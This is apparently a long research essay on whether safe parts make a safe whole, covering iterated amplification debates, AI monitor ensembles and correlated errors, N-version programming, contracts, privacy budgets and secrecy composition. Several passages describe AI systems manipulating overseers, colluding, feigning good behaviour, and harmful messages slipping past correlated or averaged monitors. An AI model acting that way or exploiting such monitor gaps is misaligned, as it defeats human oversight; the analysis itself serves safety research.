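- If the group is aligned, so is the model distilled from it.

If all three premises hold, every assistant in the series is aligned, however capable it becomes. The second is the closure question again, with "aligned" in place of "safe".

The 2018 experiments measured whether the method could learn to solve small algorithmic problems, so they did not test any of the three premises. Christiano and Amodei wrote at the time that they had explored the methods only in a preliminary way.

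### Knowledge that no member of the group has

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, objected in 2018 that the second premise needs a further assumption, and said he couldn't tell which one Christiano intended. He borrowed an example from the philosopher John Searle, in which a person who knows no Chinese sits in a room and follows written rules for turning Chinese questions into Chinese answers. The room can hold a conversation that the person can't follow, and the person couldn't use it to order the food they like. Yudkowsky argued that the room need not share the person's good intentions, just as it doesn't share their ignorance of Chinese.

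The same goes for a crowd of kind people who each carry out one tiny step of a computer program. Letting them depart from the rules when they see fit wouldn't help, because none of them can tell what the program is doing.

Yudkowsky holds that an agent's alignment extends only to what it understands, while amplification is supposed to produce groups that understand more than any member. He imagined assistants that each run for one day, start out knowing only arithmetic and can learn algebra by the evening. Hessian-free optimisation, a way of training neural networks, relies on calculus and has no everyday analogy. He suspected that a series of these assistants could invent it only by running some larger program without understanding it. If that program also worked to win the assistants' approval, he expected it to manipulate them.

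He also worried about distillation. Suppose developers train an AI to write a program that solves a Rubik's Cube. They can easily check that it does, but it is much harder to check that the program doesn't also do something else, such as use the computer's memory chips to send phone signals. An imperfect imitation of a good person might likewise have harmful features that nobody can detect, and each new assistant imitates a group that already contains imitations.

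Whether such errors grow depends on two numbers. Let $\varepsilon_n$ be the chance that $M_n$ fails badly on a question. If amplification multiplies that chance by at most $c$ and distillation adds at most $d$, then

$$\varepsilon_{n+1} \le c\,\varepsilon_n + d .$$

If a person consults two copies and goes wrong whenever either copy does, then $c = 2$. With $\varepsilon_0$ and $d$ both equal to 0.1%, the bound reaches 51% after eight rounds. If $c$ is 0.5 instead, the bound never rises above 0.2%.

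### Christiano's replies

Christiano agreed that aligned parts don't guarantee an aligned whole. He compared assuming otherwise to saying that a system made of aligned neurons is aligned. He relied on a narrower claim, arguing that misalignment comes from particular kinds of optimisation, meaning a search for whatever scores best by some measure. He wanted to start with weak assistants that contain no harmful search, combine them in a way that adds none, and repeat. He conceded that this fails if groups can become more capable only by running a search they don't control. He thought the disagreement was about how far thinking can be split into pieces, and hoped to settle it by experiment.

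To counter growing errors, he proposes reliability amplification, which combines several runs of an unreliable assistant into a more reliable one. Suppose a person asks ten questions and any wrong answer spoils the result. If each answer is wrong 1% of the time, the group fails almost 10% of the time, like the ten-step chain. If three copies answer each question and the majority wins, each answer is wrong only about 0.03% of the time and the group fails about 0.3% of the time. That is below the 1% failure rate of a single assistant, so $c$ is below 1. But the arithmetic assumes that the copies fail independently, and copies of one model are likely to fail on the same inputs.

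Christiano also appeals to corrigibility, the disposition to help people find and fix one's mistakes and not to resist correction. He argues that an assistant that roughly shares its user's aims should want to be corrected, because the user wants that. Small flaws would then tend to shrink from round to round. This seems plausible for flaws the assistant can recognise, but less so for Yudkowsky's room, where the members can't report a problem because they don't know what they are computing.

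To address hidden flaws in training, Christiano would have the amplified group inspect the model it is training. The group should always be slightly more capable than the model. Buck Shlegeris, his co-author on the 2018 paper, guessed Yudkowsky would reply that even a dim first assistant might require a learning system so powerful that dangerous optimisation could arise inside it before any aligned overseer exists to inspect it.

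These objections concern different premises. The Chinese room would be a problem even if $M_0$ were perfectly aligned and every distillation exact, so that objection is about composition. The Rubik's Cube problem can arise in training a single model. Shlegeris's version concerns $M_0$, and if it is right, the induction has no base case. Yudkowsky himself thought that a civilisation of long-lived copies of Christiano could do good things, though it might still go wrong as a civilisation. Much of his pessimism was therefore about short-lived, weak or inexact copies, and less about groups as such.

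### Splitting problems among people

Amplification works only if hard questions can be broken into pieces that someone can handle without seeing the rest. The research organisation Ought (2020) tested this with people. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and made a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert then built an argument for the claim out of smaller claims and short quotations, and a second expert added quotations against it. Each judge saw only one step of the argument. Ought counted a claim as true only if every step looked valid.

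| What the judges had between them | Correct verdicts | Accepted claims that were true | True claims accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 55% | 100% | 8% |
| Claim and quotations | 65% | 82% | 36% |
| Claim, smaller claims and quotations | 69% | 91% | 42% |

The method caught some bad arguments, but these figures overstate how well it worked. Ought chose the rules for combining judgements after seeing the data, and chose them separately for each row. For the deepest arguments, two other rules gave correct verdicts only 59% and 55% of the time. The data covered about 50 arguments, and judges disagreed widely about the same step.

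The mistakes are more informative than the averages. One false claim was that a film featured high-school activists. In the supporting quotations, the reviewer called the characters "kids" and "brats", and a judge who saw only those could reasonably accept the claim. The reviewer meant immature adults, but the evidence for that was scattered through the review and wouldn't fit into a short quotation. In other arguments, the smaller claims seemed to support the main one but left a gap that the judges missed. Under one rule, nine false claims passed, and in eight of those, judges had overlooked missing evidence.

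In an earlier Ought experiment, people worked on programming puzzles in relay, each spending a few minutes and leaving notes for the next. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, heard from a participant that people mostly repeated one another's work until somebody ignored the notes and solved the whole puzzle. Wentworth took this to confirm what anyone who has worked in a company should expect. In a 2022 polemic, which he said was harsher than his considered view, he called Christiano's tree of assistants an infinite bureaucracy. He wrote that real bureaucracies are full of decent people trying to help but still work badly because coordination is hard.

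Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, had predicted the relay's failure but drew a milder conclusion. He argued that copies of one model would share a goal, and that developers could work out a good way for them to cooperate and give it to every copy, whereas a company has to train each employee. Wentworth accepted the second point and said it should be tested. He doubted that a shared goal would help much, because he had seen plenty of coordination trouble at startups of about 20 people who wanted the same thing.

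These experiments mostly test capability, and failing to solve a puzzle is different from being misaligned. But Wentworth also described a way for a well-meaning group to go wrong. An assistant deep in the tree sets its task aside and reports that the person at the top urgently needs to hear some argument. If the argument is persuasive, the next assistant passes it on, whether or not it is true. A large tree produces many such messages, and the most persuasive ones reach the top. No assistant has to want this, and inspecting them one at a time wouldn't reveal it, because the selection happens between them.

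Later work with AI agents suggests that the answer depends on the task, since teams did well on the Fermat proof and on financial analysis but badly on planning. Christiano's scheme requires more than success on some tasks, because a single step that nobody can break down or check may make the answer that depends on it wrong.

### General ability from limited services

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, doubts that very capable AI has to be a single agent with goals of its own. In his model, comprehensive AI services, many systems each do a bounded task, such as translating a text or designing a part, and together they cover everything a general intelligence could do. One of these services is building new services. In a talk at EA Global (2018), he said this technology is not itself an agent but can produce useful agents.

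A system of rational agents need not behave like one large rational agent. Many people had assumed it would, but Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, calls the case for this extraordinarily weak. For example, three agents might rank three options in the orders A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. By majority vote, the group prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. The group's preferences are circular even though each agent's are consistent, so the group isn't maximising anything. Drexler adds that services can compete or criticise one another's plans, and that a component can't pass on information it never received. Developers can use both facts to help control the system.

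A group that doesn't act as a single maximiser can still do harm. Drexler expects unintended, perverse interactions between services to be routine, and warns that linked services might start to behave like an agent nobody designed. He leaves the conditions for avoiding this to further study.

In *Comments on CAIS*, Richard Ngo (2019) replied that the plan faces a dilemma because powerful services are hard to make safe individually, while weak ones are hard to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent. He gave his own essay as an example of work that doesn't divide well, since he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind while writing. He thought the difficulty of dividing work counted less against iterated amplification, which can split tasks through layers that people can't follow, as long as people can do the smallest tasks.

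Ngo also asked what would combine the services. A service that assigns work to all the others needs broad knowledge and must carry out long plans. If it has goals of its own, it can use harmless services to pursue them. Drexler could answer that this overseer would itself consist of bounded services, and Ngo thought the disagreement would then be about how well an overseer divided in this way could compete.

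Part of Drexler's account is out of date. Many of today's specialised agents are the same general model given different instructions and tools, so having a narrow task no longer implies that an agent has narrow capabilities. His point about the structure of groups doesn't depend on the agents being narrow.

### General intelligence spread over a network

In Christiano's scheme, a developer can stop and check between rounds. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) considers a system with no such developer. It argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI) may first appear as a "patchwork" of agents that each fall short of it. To produce a financial report, for example, one agent might search for news, another extract figures from company filings and another analyse the trends, while an orchestrator writes the summary. None could produce the report alone. Across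 enough kinds of task, such a network could match a person's general abilities even though nobody set out to build it.

Tomašev and colleagues offer no experiment that tests this hypothesis. They support it partly by pointing to the limits of single agents, most of which, when they wrote, could handle only software tasks that take a person under three hours. Leading models now often finish tasks that take a day or more, which weakens the case that groups will reach general intelligence first. The safety argument holds either way, because capable agents will still interact. Tomašev and colleagues warn that groups may collude or fail to coordinate in ways that nobody could predict from the individual agents, and that responsibility may be hard to assign. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) takes up the hypothesis and describes a gap between verifying each agent and assuring the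 safety of the system.

Tomašev and colleagues would still align each agent, but they also propose rules for the market in which agents trade, monitoring of the network, and outside regulation. They would keep that market separate from the open internet, real financial systems and critical infrastructure, and have people check outputs before they take effect. There might be no clear moment when a patchwork emerges, so they also suggest tracking the hardest tasks that groups of agents can complete and looking for stable clusters of agents that exchange unusually large amounts of information.

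## Do several monitors protect better than one?

Tomašev and colleagues propose that monitors watch any large network of agents, and AI developers already put several monitors around a single model. A monitor can miss a harmful case or raise a false alarm on a harmless one. The benefit of adding monitors depends on how developers combine their verdicts and how often the monitors fail on the same cases.

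### Turning several verdicts into one

The strictest rule blocks a case if any monitor flags it. The most lenient blocks it only if all of them do, and a majority rule lies in between. Suppose five monitors each miss 10% of harmful cases and flag 5% of harmless ones. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so an error by one monitor makes an error by another neither more nor less likely. The rules then give these results:

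| Rule | Harmful cases missed | Harmless cases flagged |
|---|---|---|
| One monitor | 10% | 5% |
| Any alarm | 0.001% | 22.6% |
| Majority | 0.86% | 0.12% |
| All alarms | 41% | 0.00003% |

Under the any-alarm rule, a harmful case gets through only if all five monitors miss it, which has probability $0.1^5$. But a harmless case also gets through only if all five pass it, which has probability $0.95^5$, or 77.4%, so the system blocks the other 22.6%. With 10,000 harmless requests a day, five monitors would raise about 2,260 false alarms, compared with 500 for a single monitor. To bring the system's false alarm rate back to 5%, developers would have to lower each monitor's rate to about 1%, usually by making it less sensitive, and it would then miss more harm. A fair comparison between a panel and a single monitor therefore keeps the false alarm rate the same.

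Many monitors give a score instead of a yes or no, and developers can average the scores and block anything above a threshold. Unlike a vote, an average takes into account how high each score is. If the threshold is 0.5 and three monitors give 0.95, 0.45 and 0.45, a majority vote lets the case through, while the average of 0.62 blocks it. But averaging can also hide a warning from the only monitor able to judge the case. Suppose only one monitor in five can read Chinese. It gives a harmful Chinese message 0.95, and the other four give it 0.1. The average is 0.27, so averaging lets the message through, as does a majority vote. Only a rule that blocks whenever any one monitor exceeds the threshold would stop it.

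Monitors in series produce the same misses and false alarms as the any-alarm rule, provided that no monitor's output influences another's, because a case gets through only if every monitor passes it. The order affects only the resources used, so it makes sense to run the least resource-intensive monitor first. A pipeline can instead have each monitor check only what the previous one flagged, which is the all-alarms rule. This reduces false alarms but lets more harm through.

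### When monitors miss the same cases

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the exact formula for two models whose errors may not be independent. If two monitors miss harmful cases at rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, and their errors have correlation $\rho$, then

$$P(\text{both miss}) = p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)} .$$

If two monitors each miss 10% of harmful cases and their errors are independent, both miss 1% of harmful cases. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, both miss $0.01 + 0.5\times0.09 = 5.5\%$. Adding the second monitor therefore removes 90% of the first one's misses if the errors are independent, but only 45% at that correlation.

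The cases that two monitors both miss can't outnumber those the better one misses alone. Under the any-alarm rule, where one alarm is enough to flag a case, adding a monitor therefore never increases the number of missed cases, but it may add only false alarms. The monitors' misses can also be negatively correlated. If two monitors each miss 10% of cases and the correlation between their misses is about −0.11, they never miss the same case.

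Correlation limits averaging too. If each of $n$ scores has a random error with variance $\sigma^2$, and the errors correlate at $\rho$, the variance of the average is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\big[1+(n-1)\rho\big],$$

which never falls below $\rho\sigma^2$, however many monitors there are. Suppose the scores of harmful and harmless cases follow two bell curves of equal width, and a single monitor with 5% false alarms misses 10% of harmful cases. Averaging five such monitors, again with 5% false alarms, misses about one harmful case in two million if their errors are independent. If the errors correlate at 0.5, it misses 1.6%, and no number of additional monitors can bring that below 0.6%.

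### Twenty-seven programs for one problem

Software engineers faced this problem decades ago. In N-version programming, separate programmers write several versions of a program from the same specification. The system runs all the versions and follows the majority. Swedish railways used a stricter form with two programs and turned the signals red whenever the programs disagreed.

The method relies on different programmers making different mistakes. In 1986, Knight and Leveson tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They had 27 students at two universities each write a program for a simple anti-missile system that decides from radar reflections whether to launch an interceptor. Each program had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, so that the tests would not filter out shared mistakes. Knight and Leveson then ran all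 27 programs on a million more random inputs and compared the results with those of a trusted program.

Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. If the failures had been independent, the expected number would have been 127, according to *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a post on the blog Shape of Code. On two of the inputs, eight programs failed at once.

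About half of the faults involved more than one program. For example, four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which can give the wrong answer once the computer rounds its numbers. Students at both universities made the same mistakes. Knight and Leveson concluded that calculations that assume the versions fail independently can overstate how reliable the combination is. They did not conclude that multiple versions are useless, and they cautioned that they had tested only one problem.

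In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents. The agents wrote 69 programs from the original specification, 23 in each of three programming languages, and 48 passed the first tests. According to the Shape of Code post, there were 426 joint failures in Pascal (6 expected if failures were independent), 424 in Python (57 expected) and 424 in Rust (6 expected). The similar totals suggest that the shared mistakes came from the problem or its specification rather than the programming language. Combining versions was still more reliable on average than using a single program.

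### Cases that are hard for everyone

Programmers who never speak to each other can still fail together if some inputs are harder than others. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, write $\theta(x)$ for the proportion of all programs, across the whole population of possible programmers, that would fail on input $x$. For two programs picked at random, the probability that both fail is

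$$\mathbb{E}[\theta^2] = (\mathbb{E}[\theta])^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\theta).$$

If two programs failed independently, the probability that both fail on the same input would be the square of their average failure probability. In Eckhardt and Lee's model, the actual probability is higher by the variance in difficulty across inputs. That variance is zero only if every input is equally hard, which Eckhardt and Lee thought unlikely in most applications. Knight and Leveson's students, when asked which parts of the problem were hardest, gave very similar answers.

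Suppose every monitor catches the same 80% of harmful cases, and each independently has a 50% chance of missing any of the other 20%, the hard cases. Each monitor then misses 10% of harmful cases overall. Two monitors both miss $0.2\times0.5^2=5\%$, instead of the 1% expected if their misses were independent across all harmful cases. If one alarm is enough to flag a case, five monitors miss 0.6%, which is still a large improvement over one. If flagging a case takes a majority of the five, they miss half of the hard cases, or 10% of all harmful cases, the same as a single monitor. If each monitor instead misses hard cases 60% of the time, a majority vote of five misses 68% of them, and adding more voters raises that rate further.

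One way to reduce joint failures is to build the monitors by different methods. *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* extends Eckhardt and Lee's model to programs written by different methods and shows that using different methods lowers the probability that the programs fail together. Ideally, two monitors would miss different cases. If one can miss only a certain 20% of harmful cases and the other can miss only a separate 20%, at least one of them catches each case.

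However, keeping teams apart can make errors in the requirements harder to catch. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) reports that Airbus used diverse software in several aircraft, while Boeing decided against it for the 777 because separate versions would restrict communication between software and system engineers, who could otherwise catch such errors together. Littlewood and colleagues knew of no catastrophe that anyone had traced to software design faults in a system with diverse versions, but they had too little data to tell whether putting the same effort into a single version would have achieved more.

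Testing for independence takes many cases. Showing with 99% confidence that a system fails at most once in 10,000 cases requires about 46,000 cases without a failure. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify assuming independence at the extremely low failure rates required of life-critical systems.

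### Do language models make the same mistakes?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 349 models on one set of multiple-choice questions and 71 on another. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on the first set (13% expected by chance) and 60% of the time on the second (33% expected by chance). This happened more often between models from the same company and between more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

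In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found the same trend among 130 models, using a measure that corrects for accuracy. They also had models judge each other's answers. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of a much smaller Qwen model's answers as correct, but only 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, even though the Llama model scored higher on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% against 41%). All nine judges tended to favour models that made mistakes similar to their own, even after correcting for accuracy.

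Choosing the same wrong answer is different from failing on the same question. A monitor that says only "harmful" or "harmless" has one wrong answer available, so the important number is how often two monitors are wrong about the same case. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this for nine models from seven families. The models had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent votes:

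$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho} = \frac{9}{1+8\times0.39} \approx 2.2 .$$

At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only about 2.6 independent votes. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, but if their errors were independent, this would be expected on fewer than one. When they were unanimous, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with the 99.99% expected if their errors were independent. Some of these errors may be reasonable disagreements, because Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as correct and deliberately included items that divided them.

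Correlations are similar or higher in other tasks. In *SynthAVE* (2026), which used models to check online product data, 21 judges were worth about 2.6 independent votes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three models, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among people.

A panel can therefore do worse than its best member. The table compares majority votes with the best single model in Kohli's three tests, in a test of small models as judges from *SLMJury* (2026), and in a set of legal questions from *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026):

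| Test | Models voting | Majority correct | Best model correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli, sentence pairs (MNLI) | 9 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| Kohli, sentence pairs (SNLI) | 9 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| Kohli, choosing an explanation | 9 | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| *SLMJury*, best panel of three | 3 | 89.61% | 89.55% |
| Colombian law | 15 | 84.3% | 90.5% |

The *SynthAVE* panel did beat each of its judges. A panel may also be useful when nobody knows which model is best, since it usually beats the average member. These results concern majority votes. For 98.4% of the legal questions, at least one of the 15 models answered correctly. A rule that acts on any alarm can use a single correct alarm that a majority vote would ignore, but it also acts on every false one.

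Using models from different families helps less than one might expect. In *SynthAVE*, the correlation was 0.53 within families and 0.34 between them. Gorbett and colleagues tested pairs drawn from 15 models and compared how often both models accepted a false claim, reading each model's verdict from its internal signals in two ways. With the first method, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but joint errors only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With the second, joint errors rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

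Making two monitors more accurate can reduce their joint misses more than making their misses less correlated. If each monitor has a 10% miss rate and the correlation is 0.36, the formula for joint misses gives a rate of 4.2%. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces that rate to 3.3%, while lowering both miss rates to 7% and leaving the correlation at 0.36 reduces it to 2.8%. *Decorrelation Is Not Complementarity* (Jha, 2026) also found that combining monitors helped less as the monitors became more skilled, and that choosing them from different model families brought no measurable benefit.

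### Safety techniques with the same weaknesses

Developers also combine safety techniques, hoping that if one fails, another will work. If ten techniques each fail with probability 10%, and independently, the probability that all ten fail is one in ten billion. If they all fail in the same conditions, the probability is still 10%. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, use this comparison to argue that researchers should find out which techniques share weaknesses. Dung and Mai examined seven techniques and seven conditions that might defeat them, such as a sudden jump in AI capabilities or a model that learns early in training to feign good behaviour.

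The three techniques that fit most easily into current training are training on human ratings, training on ratings from an AI, and training a strong model on a weaker model's labels. They share almost all their weaknesses. Five of the seven conditions could make all three fail, so using them together adds little protection in those conditions.

Dung and Mai see more promise in combining debate with representation engineering. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge. Representation engineering finds and changes the internal signals linked to traits such as honesty. Debate might expose a deceptive model that could fool representation engineering, while representation engineering would still work if the debaters colluded. The only condition that clearly defeats both is a model generalising dangerously from its safety training, which is a weakness of six of the seven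 techniques.

Dung and Mai reached these judgements by reasoning, without experiments, and call them exploratory. Their table lists iterated amplification as resistant to deception and collusion, but their discussion says it may be prone to both. The analysis can identify a weakness that two techniques share, but not how often the condition that triggers it will arise, so it can't provide a value for $\rho$.

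### What reaches the last monitor

In a series of monitors, the early ones remove the cases that are easy to catch. Suppose two monitors each miss 10% of harmful cases, and their misses have a correlation of 0.5. Out of 1,000 harmful cases, the early monitor lets 100 through, and the late monitor misses 55 of those. An engineer who had tested the late monitor on ordinary harmful cases would expect it to miss only 10 of the 100.

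Littlewood and colleagues describe a similar effect in debugging. Testers usually find the faults that cause frequent failures first, so the remaining faults are harder to find. In one large collection of IBM problem reports, a third of the faults would each appear only about once in 5,000 years of use.

Harmful requests also become rarer from one monitor to the next. Suppose 100 of 10,000 requests are harmful, and the early monitor flags 90 of them along with 5% of the harmless ones. It raises 495 false alarms, so about one alarm in six or seven is real. The late monitor then receives 10 harmful requests and 9,405 harmless ones. If it catches four or five of the harmful requests and also flags 5% of the harmless ones, it raises about 470 false alarms, and only about one alarm in a hundred is real. The people who review its alarms may start to dismiss them.

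Trust in the whole stack can also lead people to accept weaker parts, much as Perrow feared that redundancy would encourage risk-taking. Knight and Leveson describe proponents of N-version programming who argued that each version could be less reliable than a single program would have to be, because voting would make up the difference. One suggestion was to buy programs by mail order from hobbyists. These were proposals, not measurements of how people behave. But suppose developers replace a monitor that misses 10% of harmful cases with two cheaper ones that each miss 30%. If the errors are independent, the pair misses 9%. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the pair misses 19.5%, almost twice as many as the original monitor.

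Some proponents also wanted to save on testing by running two versions and treating any answer they agreed on as correct. Such a test can't find a mistake that both versions make. Gorbett and colleagues found a way to detect some shared mistakes without knowing the right answers. They gave two models pairs of opposite claims, such as that 61 is smaller than 72 and that 61 is larger than 72. If both models accept both claims, both have accepted a false one. But if both accept the false claim and reject the true one, their answers are consistent and the check misses the mistake.

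## Which conditions guarantee that safe parts make a safe whole?

The protection a second monitor adds depends on how often both fail together, which is hard to know in advance. For some other combinations, safe parts are guaranteed to make a safe whole if a stated condition holds. Researchers in control theory, software verification, privacy and cryptography have each found such conditions for their own systems, but each condition covers only certain ways of combining parts.

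### Averages and shared limits

Every weighted average of two safe choices is safe exactly when the set of safe choices is convex, so the difficulty is finding a quantity to average whose safe set is convex. Commands that satisfy one barrier condition form a half-space, which is convex, so blending them is safe. Averaging the always-left and always-right policies was safe when done on their occupancy measures, but not when done on their action probabilities. Nobody knows the shape of the safe set for the weights of a large neural network, so model merging has no such guarantee.

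Handovers are safe if every component keeps the system inside the same invariant set of safe states, as the drone's two controllers did with the soft-minimum barrier. The system is then still in that set when the next component takes over.

A shared invariant can still fail if components act at the same time. Suppose two programs withdraw money from one account, and each first checks that the balance covers the withdrawal. If they take turns, they never overdraw the account. But if both see a balance of 100 euros and each then withdraws 80, the balance falls to −60. Database software prevents this by treating each check and the withdrawal that follows it as a single step that no other program can interrupt.

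### A quota for each valve

A contract states what a component assumes about its surroundings and what it guarantees in return. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) gives the example of an agent that pays refunds. The agent assumes that a policy service supplies valid authorisation, and it guarantees to stay within the authorised limit. If the service supplies the wrong limit and the agent pays out too much, the service is at fault.

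Let $A$ be the set of behaviours in which the assumption holds, $G$ the set in which the guarantee holds, and $[\![M]\!]$ the set of behaviours that component $M$ can produce. The component satisfies its contract when

$$[\![M]\!] \subseteq G \cup \overline{A},$$

where $\overline{A}$ contains every behaviour outside $A$. In other words, whenever the assumption holds, so does the guarantee.

Contracts can prevent the tank overflow in the original example. The tank's contract guarantees that it won't overflow, assuming that it starts empty and receives at most 100 litres. The designer gives each of the two valves a quota of 50 litres, and each valve's contract guarantees that it stays within that quota. The example's 60-litre valves would fail inspection because they exceed it. Any two valves that pass will release at most 100 litres in total, so nobody has to test them together.

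Quotas also reject some safe systems. Valves that release 70 and 30 litres would be safe together, but the first exceeds its quota. The guarantee also holds only if the list of assumptions is complete and correct. If the tank already holds 10 litres, or somebody connects a third valve, it can overflow even though both original valves stay within their quotas. As with minimal unsafe sets, someone has to anticipate the dangerous interaction.

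In *Contracts for System Design* (2018), Benveniste, Caillaud and colleagues define a contract more generally as a set of correct implementations and a set of legal environments. They require that correct implementations of the parts' contracts always combine into a correct implementation of the system's contract, so that suppliers can work separately. According to *Contract-Based Decomposition of Temporal Logic Specifications for Networked Systems under Arbitrary Partitions* (2026), combining contracts gives the strongest contract that any system built from components meeting them is sure to satisfy.

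Benveniste and colleagues think contracts may be most valuable at the start of a project, because writing down assumptions exposes incompatible ones before anyone builds the parts. They list gaps that often cause trouble between carmakers and suppliers, including missing information about how components interfere through shared resources.

### Promises that depend on each other

The valves' quotas are unconditional, but components often rely on one another. Suppose each valve is guaranteed to stay within 50 litres if the other does. Read as plain "if–then" statements, these guarantees still allow both valves to release 60 litres, because neither condition would then hold. The two guarantees therefore don't prove that the tank is safe.

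Abadi and Lamport (1995), in *Conjoining Specifications*, solve this by requiring each component to keep its guarantee for at least one step longer than its surroundings satisfy its assumption. Both valves start within their quotas. If both have stayed within them up to step $t$, each valve's assumption has held up to step $t$, so each must keep its guarantee at step $t+1$, whatever the other does at that step. By induction, neither ever exceeds its quota. This requirement replaced an earlier formulation by Abadi and Lamport that allowed a component to break its guarantee if its surroundings later violated its assumption.

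The induction works only for guarantees that a component can violate at a definite moment. Abadi and Lamport describe two processes that each hold a number, initially 0, and repeatedly copy the other's number. If each is guaranteed to stay at 0 as long as the other does, both stay at 0. But suppose each is instead guaranteed to reach 1 eventually if the other does. Each process satisfies this guarantee because it copies the other's number, yet together they stay at 0 forever. Two agents that each wait for the other to begin would get stuck in the same way.

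Abadi and Lamport proved in *Composing Specifications* (1993) that circular reasoning is valid if every assumption is only that something bad never happens. The guarantees can also include that something good eventually happens. Maier showed in *Compositional Circular Assume-Guarantee Rules Cannot Be Sound and Complete* that a compositional rule for this kind of reasoning either misses some true conclusions or allows some false ones.

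### Budgets that add

Some risks add up in a known way, so designers can ration them as they rationed the water. Differential privacy, a standard for publishing statistics about people, is the clearest example. The publisher adds random noise to each answer so that no single person's record has much effect on it. An analysis $M$ has privacy level $\varepsilon$ if, for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one person's record and any set $R$ of possible results,

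$$P\big(M(D)\in R\big) \le e^{\varepsilon}\, P\big(M(D')\in R\big).$$

At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, one person's record can raise the probability of a result by at most about 10.5%.

If $k$ analyses of the same data each have level $\varepsilon$ and use fresh noise, publishing all the results has level at most $k\varepsilon$. The probability of a particular list of results is a product of $k$ probabilities. One person's record changes each of them by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon}$, so it changes the product by a factor of at most $e^{k\varepsilon}$. The bound holds even if the analyst chooses each question after seeing the previous answers. A publisher who limits the total level to 1 can therefore allow ten analyses at level 0.1 without knowing the questions in advance.

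Failure probabilities add similarly along a chain of agents, but an agent's failure rate depends on its inputs, while the level $\varepsilon$ holds for every possible dataset.

Exact statistics have no such level. If a company publishes its total payroll before and after one employee leaves, anyone can subtract to find that person's salary, though neither total reveals it alone. Reusing noise also breaks the guarantee. If a hospital adds the same random number to its count of all patients and its count of patients with a certain disease, subtracting one from the other gives the exact number of patients without the disease. Someone also has to track the total budget, because two departments with separate budgets of 1 can use 2 between them.

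### Two offices that leak together

Secrecy is often lost when systems are combined. McLean (1996), in *A general theory of composition for a class of "possibilistic" properties*, traces the problem to 1987 work by Daryl McCullough, who showed that two systems that leak nothing alone can leak when connected.

In a simplified version of McCullough's example, two offices handle confidential messages. Office A receives messages from clients and wants to hide how many it receives. Each office may also send any number of dummy messages. At closing time, each publishes whether the total number of messages it has sent and received is odd or even.

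Neither office alone reveals anything about what it received. If office A publishes "odd", its clients may have sent three messages or four, because A may have sent any number of dummies. Now suppose the offices send their dummies to each other. The clients send A three messages, A sends B four, and B sends A two. A counts nine and B counts six, so they publish "odd" and "even". Both offices count every dummy, so their totals differ by the number of client messages. Anyone who sees two different results therefore knows that the clients sent an odd number.

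The leak depends on the loop between the offices. If B sent its dummies somewhere other than A, its total would include messages that A never counted, and comparing the two results would reveal nothing. This fits Zakinthinos and Lee's theorem that noninterference composes when there is no feedback.

McCullough (1990), in *A hookup theorem for multilevel security*, describes restrictiveness, a stronger property that is preserved when systems are connected. *A Unifying Approach to the Security of Distributed and Multi-Threaded Programs* explains that McCullough proposed it because an earlier property, nondeducibility, was not preserved. Roughly, after receiving any confidential message, a restrictive system must be able to continue in a way that looks no different to outsiders.

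The offices fail this test because a client's message that reaches A one second before closing changes the result A publishes, and A has no time to send a dummy to cancel it. A could hide the message only by having sent a different number of dummies earlier. Someone who observes only A can't rule that out, but B has counted those dummies too.

One repair is to let the offices send more dummies after closing time and publish their results one after the other. The last office to publish can still make its result odd or even, whatever the clients sent. More generally, a restrictive system hides a secret by changing only its later messages. The system that receives those messages can hide the changes in the same way, because it treats them as additional confidential inputs.

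Even restrictiveness covers only whether something is possible, not how likely it is. For example, if the repaired offices rarely send dummy messages, two matching results still suggest that the clients sent an even number of messages.

### Why comparisons between runs are fragile

Connecting components usually restricts their behavior, because what each one does must be compatible with what the others do. In every run of the whole system, each component behaves in a way it could have behaved alone. So a component that never produces a bad event in any surroundings won't produce one in the connected system either.

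McCullough's kind of secrecy also requires that, for every run and every alternative secret, another run exists that looks the same from outside. Connecting a second component can remove that other run or make it look different. Office A relied on a run with one more dummy, but in that run B would have published a different result.

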